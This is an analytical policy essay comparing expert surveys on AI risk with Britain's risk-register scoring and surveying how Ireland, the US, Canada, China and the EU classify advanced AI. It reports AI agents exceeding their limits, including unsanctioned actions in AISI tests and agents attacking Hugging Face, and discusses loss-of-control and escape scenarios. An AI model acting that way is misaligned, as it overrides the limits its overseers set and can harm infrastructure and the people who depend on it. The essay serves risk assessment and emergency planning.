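For each threat, the experts estimated how likely it was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years. They separately judged how severe the harm could be if it happened, and whether existing government measures were adequate. The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer. Each death figure labels a category of harm that an event could also reach through injuries or economic cost.

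| Threat | At least 55% likely to do moderate harm | At least 41 deaths if it happens | Over 1,000 deaths if it happens | Measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | Not given | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

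The experts considered loss of control the least likely of the five threats but the most dangerous. They also disagreed about it a good deal. The published estimate is 10 to 20%, but nearly a fifth of them thought it was more likely than not to cause at least moderate harm by 2030.

The experts gave the ratings in the last column before December 2025, when the Australian government released a National AI Plan and announced an AI safety institute, according to University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025). The study's organisers had asked for such an institute. The charity Good Ancestors still quoted the range of 78 to 93% in its April 2026 submission, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026). Some of the experts might still call the measures inadequate, but nobody seems to have surveyed them again.

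### Converting the answers into British scores

The Australian study's harm labels differ by one step from those in Britain's 2026 guide. In the study, "moderate" harm starts at nine deaths or A$20 million in economic cost. In the British guide, 9 to 40 deaths is "limited" harm, which scores 2 out of 5. So the experts were estimating the chance of an event that reaches at least the second of Britain's five impact bands.

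Their estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of loss of control over five years falls within the British band of 5 to 25%, which scores 4 for likelihood. This assumes that officials would treat the risk as an accident. If they treated it as malicious, they would assess it over two years, and the estimate would fall to about 4 to 9% if the level of danger stayed constant. The score could then be 3 or 4.

For access to dangerous capabilities, the estimate of 40 to 50% appears to score 5. But this threat involves a person who wants to do harm, so British officials would assess it over two years. If the danger is constant, the chance over that period is about 18 to 24%, which scores 4. This change of period, which wasn't necessary in the Australian study, is enough to move the study's top-ranked priority down a band.

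The median expert rated the impact of loss of control as "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs, which scores 5 on Britain's scale. The median rating for access to dangerous capabilities was "severe", meaning 201 to 1,000 deaths, which scores 4.

Loss of control therefore scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The 2026 British guide gives a pandemic the same scores, and the comparison in The Strategist is presumably based on this match.

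### Testing the comparison with a pandemic

The likelihood and impact scores for loss of control describe different events. The likelihood score of 10 to 20% is the chance of an event that kills at least nine people or does similar harm, but the impact score is for an event that kills more than 1,000. In the British register, both scores for a risk describe the same scenario. Its likelihood score of 5 to 25% for a pandemic is the chance of a pandemic like the one in the scenario, so an outbreak that kills nine people would not count.

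To score loss of control on the same basis, officials would need to know what share of harmful loss-of-control events would become catastrophes. If the chance of at least moderate harm is 10%, half of these events would have to kill more than 1,000 people for the chance of a catastrophe to reach 5%, the bottom of the pandemic's band. If the chance of at least moderate harm is 20%, a quarter would have to.

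If only one harmful event in ten became a catastrophe, the chance would be 1 to 2%, and the likelihood score would drop to 3. If only one in a hundred did, the score would be 1.

The finding that 54% of experts chose "catastrophic" can't fill this gap, because it doesn't show what share of events would be catastrophic. The experts were also judging "potential" severity, so some may have pictured the typical case and others the worst one.

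Even a true match on the grid would be loose, because the top impact band has no upper limit. Loss of control could be far milder than the British pandemic scenario or, if the most worried researchers are right, far worse. The survey's results can't show which, because its categories don't separate death tolls above 1,000.

The organisers also wrote that all five AI threats exceed traditional security risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. That claim is hard to accept in the case of unreliable agents. Fewer than half of the experts expected failures by these agents to kill more than 40 people or do equivalent damage, so the threat can rank above a serious terrorist attack only because it is so likely. Some of the harm might come from many small failures over a year, which British officials would class as a chronic problem.

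Most of the experts in the study didn't regard loss of control as a remote possibility. Their answers are compatible with a likelihood score of 4 on the British scale, but also with a 3 or lower, depending on an assumption they weren't asked about. British officials could repeat the exercise fairly easily, since the organisers have offered their definitions and scenarios to government agencies. The officials would need to change one question to ask how likely the worst plausible case is.

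### Two larger surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 international experts on 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's ratings and reasons. The panel included academics, government policymakers, staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Each expert estimated severity only for risks in their own field.

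Their threshold for catastrophe was much higher than the Australian one. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before.

Loss of control was not one of the 24 risks. The closest are misalignment and "dangerous capabilities", which include an AI's ability to spread copies of itself. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at about 17%, falling to 9% if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% with the same precautions. All four estimates would score 4 for likelihood in Britain.

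There are good reasons not to take them literally. If the 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way, because they didn't ask about the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. But the correlation would have to be very strong to bring the total down to a level most people would find believable.

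The Australian study's estimate of 10 to 20% for loss of control is about the same as the MIT panel's 17% for a catastrophe from misalignment, even though the Australian threshold is nine deaths. A million deaths spread evenly around the world would include roughly 3,000 Australians, so nearly any global catastrophe of that size would also pass the Australian threshold, and the smaller event should be much more likely. The panels had different members and considered somewhat different subjects, and a catastrophe could be purely financial, but people who answer such questions don't seem to adjust their estimates much when the size of the disaster changes.

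Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues point out that the results are hard to compare, because one tournament set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. They consider their own figures consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. On the British scale, a tenfold difference can move a risk by two bands, since a 9% chance scores 4 and a 0.9% chance scores 2.

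The researchers describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. In its account of the study, MIT goes further and argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. That may be true of a measured 10%, such as the failure rate of a type of valve, but an average of opinions is a weaker basis for that judgment, especially when the experts could have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind.

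The respondents to the third survey were closer to the officials who write risk assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* presents answers from 111 national security professionals, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Many of those with US government experience had worked for the defence department, the state department or the White House, and nearly a quarter of the respondents had served for 20 years or more. However, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they weren't typical officials.

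A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. This event is stricter than the one in the Australian study, and the period is longer than the one Britain uses. The 33% is also the share of respondents who expected the event, not the probability that it will happen. If a third of respondents thought the event 60% likely and the rest 1% likely, the average would be about 20%, but the median would be 1%.

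Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That overstates the result, because only a third of respondents said they expected this.

Forty per cent of respondents also saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Of those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk was at or above the level they would accept. This second result doesn't depend on anyone's probability being right, and it may be more useful to ministers, who have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

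The institute says the recent incidents with frontier models all happened after the survey closed, but the attack on Hugging Face took place in the last week of fieldwork. Respondents could hardly have taken it into account, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents.

| Source | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors | Loss of control that does at least moderate harm in Australia | 5 years | 10–20% likely |
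| Saeri and colleagues | Global catastrophe from misalignment | About 5 years | About 17% likely, or 9% with precautions |
| Institute for Security and Technology | AI beyond human control with no way to regain it | 10 years | 33% of respondents expect it |

The three surveys are less independent than they appear. Alexander Saeri contributed to the Australian study before he led the MIT one, and the leaders of the other two surveys are both contributing authors on the MIT study. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the American survey. A bank paid for the MIT study and reviewed its design, but had no part in the analysis.

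British officials also rely on judgement when they score events that have never happened, so they can legitimately use surveys of experts. But the surveys lack a single written scenario that all the experts assess and other experts then challenge.

### Whether loss of control would be sudden

Surveys cannot settle whether loss of control should have its own entry among Britain's acute risks. The case for one depends on five claims: that the event could be sudden, that it would do enough damage to qualify, that officials could assess it within their time horizon, that general emergency planning would miss something important, and that an entry would change how the country prepares.

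On suddenness, Good Ancestors argues that a compromised AI model used in several kinds of critical infrastructure could cause cascading harm within hours. This example involves tampering, but a misaligned model with the same access could presumably act as fast. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took only three days.

Several researchers, however, expect people to lose control of AI gradually, with no clear moment at which it happens. If they are right, the chronic list would be a better place for this risk.

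But a slow cause can produce a sudden emergency. An AI system might spend a year quietly gaining access to hospital networks, and the hospitals would still have an emergency on the day it locked them out. The objection is much stronger for passive loss of control, which belongs with the chronic risks.

### Whether the harm would be large enough

An entry in the British register must describe something that could do substantial damage at a national level. In the Australian study, 74% of the experts thought that loss of control would kill at least 41 people or do similar damage if it happened, but sceptics can point out that the actual incidents have been small. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some agents reached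 real systems outside the test, but the institute found no resulting real-world harm, so predicting a national disaster from this evidence means extrapolating from near misses.

Officials also list other events that have not happened, such as a nuclear miscalculation and "disease X". A risk does not have to be catastrophic to be listed either. The register includes a scenario for a cyber attack on a water company that has a moderate impact, with at most 200 deaths.

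Suppose an AI agent spread through a supplier's software to four water companies and regained access each time engineers removed it. If each company suffered as badly as the one in the existing scenario, up to 800 people could die, which scores 4. Such a scenario would qualify for an entry without assuming human extinction or even human-level AI.

A scenario like this would leave out permanent loss of control, the outcome that worries many researchers most. Officials could add a second, more extreme scenario, as they do for other risks that vary greatly. If they couldn't agree on the extreme scenario, a moderate one would still be more useful to planners than none.

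### Whether officials could give it a score

False precision is probably the most serious objection to an entry. Once the government publishes a number for a risk, people will quote it as if it were a measurement. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found no agreed method for assessing how likely loss of control is, or when AI might become capable of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely, so an average of their estimates would reflect neither group's view.

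Some of this objection applies to the whole register, and officials can already show their uncertainty, as they did by giving a very wide range for digital resilience failure.

Estimating in steps would also be more honest than making a single guess. The Singapore document recommends something similar for research, estimating how likely each of the most promising methods of control is to succeed. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented figures, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI systems capable of resisting removal exist within five years, a 10% chance that one then escapes, and a 50% chance that the escape does national damage. Multiplying the three gives 2%, which scores 3.

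If all three guesses were double the true values, the correct result would be 0.25%, which scores 2. If they were all half the true values, it would be 16%, which scores 4. The answer could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction and still fall outside the top and bottom bands. The calculation also shows which guess matters and what would change it. Tests of whether agents resist removal could change the first guess, and better security at AI companies would lower the second.

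This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the steps may be no better understood than the whole. But leaving the risk off the grid can also mislead readers, and a wide range with a low confidence rating would probably mislead fewer of them than a precise figure or a blank.

The five-year horizon is a separate difficulty, because the July 2026 register looks ahead only to July 2031. The median respondent to the Institute for Security and Technology survey gave 2032 as the best guess for human-level AI and was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2040. If those respondents are right, the escape of a human-level system probably won't be possible within the register's period, though the chance that it will be isn't negligible.

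Officials could deal with this by treating the two problems separately. An acute entry could describe agents not much more capable than today's, which fall well within the register's five-year range. Officials could add the human-level system to the Chronic Risks Analysis, whose current entry doesn't mention it. The published method for that analysis allows them to look 20 years ahead, so the system could stay there until it is expected within five years.

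### What general emergency plans would miss

A supporter of the all-hazards approach could say that a separate AI entry would only repeat preparations that other entries already require. Australia relies on a similar idea. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, leaves the most serious AI risks to the home affairs department, the intelligence agencies and the police.

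General plans cover most of the consequences of losing control of an AI system, but not how to stop the cause. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has proposed measures for this that a plan for floods or power cuts has no reason to include. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary of the centre's proposals by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists powers to demand information from AI companies, to direct what they do, and to restrict access to a model during a crisis. The centre also wants companies to report serious incidents and the country to test its readiness regularly, with leading AI companies taking part.

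Information is also scarce. Good Ancestors argues that a minister can't judge whether a model threatens national security without knowing its capabilities, known weaknesses and safety test results. Australia requires reports of serious aircraft incidents and monitors the harmful effects of medical devices, but the charity found no equivalent for AI failures in critical infrastructure.

Planners also can't assume that the operators of a system will know how to stop it. In the American survey's section for cyber security specialists, 48% said that regaining control of a rogue cyber AI would depend entirely on how it had been set up. About a quarter weren't confident or thought it might be impossible, and nobody was highly confident. Knowing only that it depends on the setup is little help during an emergency, so somebody would have to find out beforehand which setups let operators regain control.

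A more modest alternative is to add a runaway agent to the existing cyber entries as a variation. This would be quick, and the owner of the water entry already knows how to keep water flowing. But if one agent attacked water companies, hospitals and banks at once, the owners of three entries would each be looking for the same cause and calling the same AI company. Unless one of them had authority over the others, they could easily give the company conflicting instructions. It would probably be better for the existing owners to handle the damage and for one department to be responsible for finding and stopping the system.

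A minister could do that without a register entry by giving a department the job. With an entry, everyone else would also know which department was responsible.

### Whether an entry would change anything

An entry would require a department to plan for the event, though Britain's experience with pandemics shows that a high ranking doesn't guarantee a good plan. A badly chosen AI scenario could also lead planners to prepare for the wrong emergency, as the influenza scenario did before Covid-19. A country that planned for an AI agent in the water system might be unprepared for one in the banks. Officials could reduce this risk by planning for the steps that different scenarios have in common, such as finding the AI system and cutting off its access to computers.

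Another reason to doubt that a public entry would add much is that the classified assessment may already include loss of control. If it does, the relevant officials already have a scenario, and critics are wrong to accuse the government of ignoring the risk. A detailed public entry could also help a criminal who wanted to release an agent that nobody could call back, by showing which systems the government thought were hardest to defend.

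The government faced the same choice over cyber attacks on the police, and in 2026 it decided it could publish an entry. It could do the same for loss of control by publishing the consequences, the responsible department and the capabilities needed, while keeping the method of escape secret. A hospital manager planning for a week without the hospital's software doesn't need to know how an agent got into it.

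## How Ireland, the United States, Canada, China and the EU classify advanced AI

British officials have to classify advanced AI as either a scored emergency or an unscored long-term problem, but other governments classify it differently. Ireland includes it in an unscored list of strategic risks. The United States deals with catastrophic risks from new technologies mainly through its homeland security department, and China reportedly names AI safety in its national emergency plan. These classifications differ in what they cover, and even more in what action they require.

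### Ireland's list of strategic risks

Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment. The Department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister's department) publishes the list of strategic risks, and the Department of Defence scores possible emergencies. AI appears by name on the strategic list.

The Irish government started its list of risks in 2014 in response to the 2008–2009 financial crisis, according to the OECD's *Country case study*, a review of how Ireland manages new dangers. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies.) Officials designed the process, which includes a public consultation, to guard against "group think". Risks can be listed without a probability estimate, which makes them easy to add early. The government credits past editions with drawing early attention to Brexit, housing shortages and pandemics.

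Ireland first named AI in the title of a national risk entry in 2024. Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2023*, published on 3 August 2023, the day AI first entered the British register, had an entry for "Disruptive technology". According to Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023), officials expected "extraordinary change" from generative AI and warned that AI and automation could displace or reshape jobs. They also warned that people could use AI to produce disinformation, deepfakes and conspiracy theories that might distort markets or cause political instability. The next edition, published on 16 September 2024, renamed the entry "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies".

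The harms that Hot Press quotes are all problems of present-day AI, in which somebody misuses AI or an employer replaces workers with it. The 2024 label is broad enough to include both a human-level system that escapes control and a faulty chatbot. Human-level AI has since appeared in Irish policy advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), from NESC, a council that advises the government on economic and social policy, uses the terms artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability. It isn't a risk assessment, though, and doesn't require any department to prepare for anything.

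The strategic list creates very few duties. The OECD found that officials present the risks together without ranking them, recommend no measures and assign no owners. The heads of all government departments review the list, ministers discuss it in cabinet, and the government lays it before parliament. Each department then decides for itself what to do. One Irish official told the OECD that the centre of government doesn't "have reach inside in the departments" to see how well they forecast emerging risks.

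Britain also leaves AI unscored, but its departments must show how AI affects the emergencies they are responsible for. An Irish department could accept the AI entry without acting on it. However, Irish officials can list AI without first agreeing on the worst plausible case, and work on a British entry would probably stall at that step.

### What Ireland scores

The Irish Department of Defence's assessment is much closer to the British register, with reasonable worst-case scenarios, scores for likelihood and impact, and confidence ratings. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, describes a five-stage process that starts when departments and agencies submit potential risks. For supply chain disruption, experts assumed that a regional conflict escalated rapidly.

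The 2023 edition of Ireland's national risk assessment, published in March 2024, lists 22 key risks. In May 2024 the minister responsible said in a reply published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2024) that the highest-rated were a pandemic, a cyber attack, disruption to a critical supply chain and an infection that resists antimicrobial drugs.

Britain classifies antimicrobial resistance as chronic and gives it no score. Resistant germs evolve in the same slow way in Ireland, but Irish officials could score drug-resistant infection because they assessed an infection, which can cause an emergency. Officials could treat AI the same way, by leaving its gradual spread on the strategic list and scoring one emergency it might cause.

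New technology can get onto the scored list. The 2023 edition added "Disruptive Use of Drones", along with damage to undersea infrastructure. Drone disruption is a discrete event, such as an airport closure, so planners know roughly what they would be dealing with. The minister did not name AI among either the highest risks or the new ones.

Irish officials identified some emerging risks in the 2023 National Risk Assessment but did not score them because they had "not reached a level of maturity" that the method could handle (*Tánaiste publishes results of National Risk Assessment 2023*, 2024). The assessment defines emerging risks as "not yet ready for full risk assessment" but likely to develop in the medium to long term. The OECD objects that this confuses "emerging" with "delayed". A danger can be poorly understood and still develop within a few days.

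That objection is especially strong for AI. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, before the agents' developer knew about it. Officials who had classified runaway agents as a medium- to long-term risk would have been wrong about the speed, even if they were right that the evidence was poor.

The OECD also points out that the Irish experts looked for emerging risks within their own fields. Experts working this way may overlook a danger that spans several fields. For example, an electricity expert might assume that the cyber group was considering AI, while the cyber group was concentrating on criminals.

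Ireland has a procedure for moving an emerging risk onto the scored list. The department responsible for the risk reports on it at each meeting of the Government Task Force on Emergency Planning, a committee of senior officials from every department. It can recommend dropping the risk, continuing to watch it or assessing it formally. Departments have used a standard template for these reports since June 2024. If an emerging risk materialised before then, a group of experts would meet to assess it and add the result to the national assessment.

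Regular reports suit AI much better than a three-year cycle. But the template is useful only if departments monitor for new risks, and one public servant told the OECD that not all of them have adopted this practice. Calling in experts after an emergency has started may work for a disease that spreads over months, but it would be late for an emergency involving an AI agent.

The practical benefit of moving up is that AI would get a specific plan. A separate Irish framework divides 50 types of emergency among eight lead departments, and each department needs a specific plan for every risk it leads on and a general one for all other crises. Without its own place in that framework, an AI emergency would come under the general plan, or under the plan for cyber attacks if officials recognised it as a cyber attack.

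### The OECD's alternative to waiting for a score

The OECD has a framework for managing "emerging critical risks", which are serious dangers that are new or changing and that governments don't yet understand well. Its seven steps run from noticing a risk to acting on it, and a country can take them all without estimating the risk's probability. In *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, the OECD tested the approach on Israel, Ireland, Korea and the United States.

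The Irish results show how a country can be good at naming dangers and much less practised at preparing for them.

| Step | Ireland's rating |
|---|---|
| Identify emerging risks | Leading |
| Assess them and share information | Established to leading |
| Check how well departments manage them and find gaps | Established |
| Recommend measures and cope with uncertainty | Progressing |
| Run exercises on emerging risks | Nascent |
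| Write flexible plans | Insufficient data |
| Carry out the recommendations | Progressing |

The ratings are worse for changing what people do than for writing reports. "How do you exercise an emerging risk?" one senior Irish official asked the OECD's researchers. One way to do this for AI is to start with a real incident, such as the July intrusion into Hugging Face. Officials could imagine a similar intrusion at an Irish hospital supplier and spend a morning working out who would need to contact whom.

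The OECD found no sign that Ireland used methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. With these methods, planners look for measures that would work tolerably in many possible futures, instead of the best measure for the most likely future. For example, a hospital would benefit from being able to disconnect a software supplier and still treat patients whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, so a planner could decide on this measure without knowing the date.

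This approach is a serious alternative to the British argument over scores, and I think governments could apply much of it to AI right away. It is less useful for setting priorities. A finance minister who can fund only two measures still has to know whether AI deserves the money more than flood defences do, and a list of measures that work in many futures is only partly helpful for deciding that.

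The OECD framework applies to any new danger and has no separate category for AI, so governments can use it for both loss of control and present-day AI. OECD recommendations aren't legally binding, so each country has to assign responsibility itself. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* concludes that giving particular institutions this responsibility helps governments identify emerging risks methodically.

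### The American law on catastrophic risk

In December 2022, the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the government to assess the worst risks, as part of the annual defence act. The law is in the federal code, under GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*.

The law defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Congress gave examples of such threats, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and, last, "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies".

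Congress did not name AI, but this wording fits loss of control well. "Development" covers a system that might escape from a laboratory before anyone released it. "Intentional or accidental" also means that American assessors, unlike British ones, do not have to choose between classifying a risk as malicious and classifying it as an accident.

Present-day AI mostly falls outside the American law, which covers only threats capable of wrecking critical infrastructure or doing significant harm to civilisation. A deepfake that costs a company $20 million falls far short of that threshold. AI that helped somebody engineer a pandemic would meet it, although the law already lists pandemics as a threat. The Irish list has nearly the opposite coverage, since Ireland's published concerns were disinformation and jobs. Few Irish officials would have had in mind the disasters that the American law covers.

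The law also differs from the British method in two ways that matter for advanced AI. It requires a list of potential threats that includes "even those that may have very low likelihood", whereas British planners leave out highly unlikely extremes. It also requires experts to estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, so they would count an AI disaster that might happen in ten years, which Britain's five-year limit excludes.

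The homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment. They must work with people chosen by the president's national security adviser, the director of the FBI, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of most federal departments. Reports go to the armed services committees of both houses of Congress, among others. The process includes people with access to intelligence and experience of planning for wars, who may be better than flood engineers at imagining an intelligent opponent. It may also make AI look like a weapon an enemy might use, when the harder problem could be a system that an American company built and lost control of.

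The law requires the secretary to send Congress a report within a year of passage and then every ten years. FEMA and the department must add a strategy for catastrophes to the federal emergency plans, and FEMA must test it in an exercise within a year. According to the text published by GovInfo, planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely out of action and that the armed forces can't do much to help. An AI disaster that large would meet the definition of a catastrophic incident, so the strategy would apply to it even without mentioning AI.

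But the law gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The secretary can assess how likely an AI system is to escape, but would need authority from another law to order a company to switch one off.

### What RAND concluded about AI

The US Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from a research centre that RAND, an American research organisation, runs for the department. The report examines AI along with asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues note that their results don't necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, so the report is not an official American classification of AI.

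They separate the risk from AI itself from its effects on other risks more clearly than any of the British, Dutch or Irish labels do. Their chart compares hazards by the quality of the evidence and by how much of the world would suffer, and it plots "Unaligned artificial general intelligence" and "AI's effects on existing risks" at different points. In their summary, they likewise describe AI as amplifying the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and separately as a technology that could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure and might lead to "human disempowerment".

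The RAND team gave at least some figures for the other hazards but no probability for an AI catastrophe. The law requires separate estimates of likelihood only where this is "reasonably feasible and credible", and the team evidently decided that for AI it wasn't.

| Event | Likelihood in the RAND assessment |
|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years |
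| Supervolcano eruption | About once in 15,000 years |
| More than 4°C of global warming | Under 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | From negligible to over 80% |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" |

The range for nuclear war is so wide that a planner can learn almost nothing from it about the likelihood, but it shows how badly the experts disagree. The team could have given a range for AI on the same basis. The label "deeply uncertain" doesn't show whether informed people are debating a probability of 0.1% or 50%, which would justify very different amounts of effort.

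The case for leaving the number out is that there is little evidence to base it on. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. By contrast, researchers can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt from deposits in rock and layers of sulphur in polar ice, even though none has erupted in recorded history and the last known eruption was about 26,500 years ago.

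Even with that record, the longest and shortest estimates of the time between eruptions differ by a factor of 50. Older studies of rock deposits put the gap as high as 714,000 years. Better methods of allowing for missing or undiscovered deposits lowered the figure to 17,000 years, and a study of ice cores gave 14,300. If eruptions happen once every 15,000 years, the chance of one in the law's 30-year period is about 0.2%. Since estimates for a well-studied natural hazard have changed this much, a first estimate for an escaped AI system could easily be wrong by more.

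I find the team's caution about likelihood easier to defend than its treatment of the response. The assessment's table of ways to manage each hazard includes several options for preventing an AI catastrophe, such as building safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and retaining the ability to roll a system back. The table lists nothing for reducing the severity of an AI catastrophe's effects, and it marks response and recovery as "not applicable, given the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes".

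That may be right for a superhuman system that nobody can stop, since there might be no one left to respond. But many loss-of-control scenarios are less extreme. If an AI system locked hospitals out of their computers, people would have to restore access whether or not anyone had predicted how the system got in. The uncertainty is a reason to prepare for several possibilities. The same law requires a strategy for feeding, sheltering and protecting people after any catastrophe, so the homeland security department needs part of the response that the table describes as not applicable.

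The team advises governments to develop plans when adequate evidence supports an assessment, which officials could take as permission to wait on AI. It also advises them to adapt their planning to uncertainties that nobody can resolve, which would mean starting now. Whether the AI assessment leads to any planning could depend on which recommendation an official thinks applies.

The assessment came out before the incidents of July 2026, which provide some of the evidence it lacked on how agents behave when they get past their limits. The law doesn't require another report until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for asteroids but far too long for AI, though the law doesn't prevent the secretary from commissioning an update sooner.

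American researchers outside government have continued to work on the classification. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, emphasises how AI worsens risks such as cyber attacks, false media and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A companion report, *Converging Risks* (2026), divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. It also examines AI as a source of threat in its own right, in terms of capability, intent and control. British officials already consider capability and intent when they assess attackers.

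### The American risk register

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the government to develop a national risk register, a kind of document Britain has published for years. The executive order put the national security adviser in charge of coordinating the work and set a 240-day deadline, which fell in mid-November 2025.

The order covers natural and malign risks to national infrastructure, such as a hurricane or a hostile state's attack on the power grid. An AI agent that breaks into the grid while pursuing a goal nobody gave it fits neither category. Officials could stretch "malign" to include it, or they could list only AI-assisted attacks by people, which are easier to classify. The 2022 law is better suited to loss of control because it covers "intentional or accidental threats". The register is better suited to less extreme events, since a risk can matter to a power company without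 threatening civilisation.

A register would address another worry about American policy. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. He applies this to AI agents and to systems of human-level ability and beyond. His argument may appeal to officials who see AI mainly as a race with other countries, because a country that comes to depend on AI gains less than it expects if it can't cope when the AI fails.

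### Canada's official profile and outside advice

Canada's federal government published the first public edition of its National Risk Profile in 2023. It concentrated on earthquakes, wildfires and floods, which have long historical records. A profile focused on these hazards creates no duty to prepare for advanced AI.

More direct Canadian work on the subject has come from outside government. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario, held a scenario workshop on AI and national security. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report, considers what might follow if developers build human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. It lists six risks:

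- physical or cyber attacks by people who misuse AI;
- economic and military decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly or badly;
- the gradual displacement of people from decisions because of excessive adoption;
- war caused by competition between AI superpowers;
- global tyranny, if a single unconstrained actor controls AI;
- an existential threat from losing control to a "rogue superintelligence".

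The list covers present-day AI, passive loss of control (the gradual displacement of people) and active loss of control (a rogue superintelligence).

Two of the other risks are hard to reduce together, because a country can fall behind by adopting AI too slowly or lose control of its decisions by adopting it too much. A minister who slows the use of AI in government to keep people in charge may add to the danger of decline, whereas building a flood wall doesn't make a flood more likely. Risk registers have no good way of showing this conflict, because each entry has its own scenario and measures. A risk owner responsible only for excessive adoption would have every reason to recommend caution, and would bear none of the consequences if the country fell behind.

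The participants' work is outside advice, so no Canadian ministry has to write a plan because of it, however bad the scenarios are. It could still save officials some time, since they would otherwise have to invent scenarios before they could assess anything.

### AI in emergency plans: China and the European Union

China revised its national emergency response plan in 2025, and the new version reportedly lists AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyber attacks. An emergency plan guides action more directly than a list of strategic risks does. Its main readers are the people who would have to respond, who need to know who is in charge and when to report an incident.

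The category's name is ambiguous, however, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An AI *anquan* incident could be a chatbot that leaks personal data, a foreign attack on a Chinese model or a system that nobody can shut down. The label therefore covers present-day AI and could include loss of control, but it doesn't prove that Chinese planners have a loss-of-control scenario.

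Chinese law also divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. An AI system that escaped from its developer could be classed as an accident or a public security incident, and British officials would face much the same choice. The classification might affect who responds first. A ministry used to industrial accidents would probably start with the company and its equipment, while the police would start by looking for a culprit.

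The European Union depends heavily on its members for information about risks. Under the EU's civil protection rules, they must report their national risk assessments to the European Commission. Ireland's defence department submitted its scored assessment in 2024 to contribute to an overview of the risks the whole Union may face. AI's named entry is in Ireland's other risk assessment, not the one submitted to the Commission.

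Ireland's choice to leave emerging risks unscored would matter more if other countries did the same. At the Irish launch, the EU's crisis commissioner, Janez Lenarčič, said the method would be an "excellent reference point" for other member states, according to the Government of Ireland. He was praising its use of foresight, but countries that copied the whole method would also leave emerging risks unscored. If most member states decided that AI wasn't ready for assessment, the Commission could receive assessments that covered floods and cyber attacks but not AI, and conclude that member states weren't very worried about AI.

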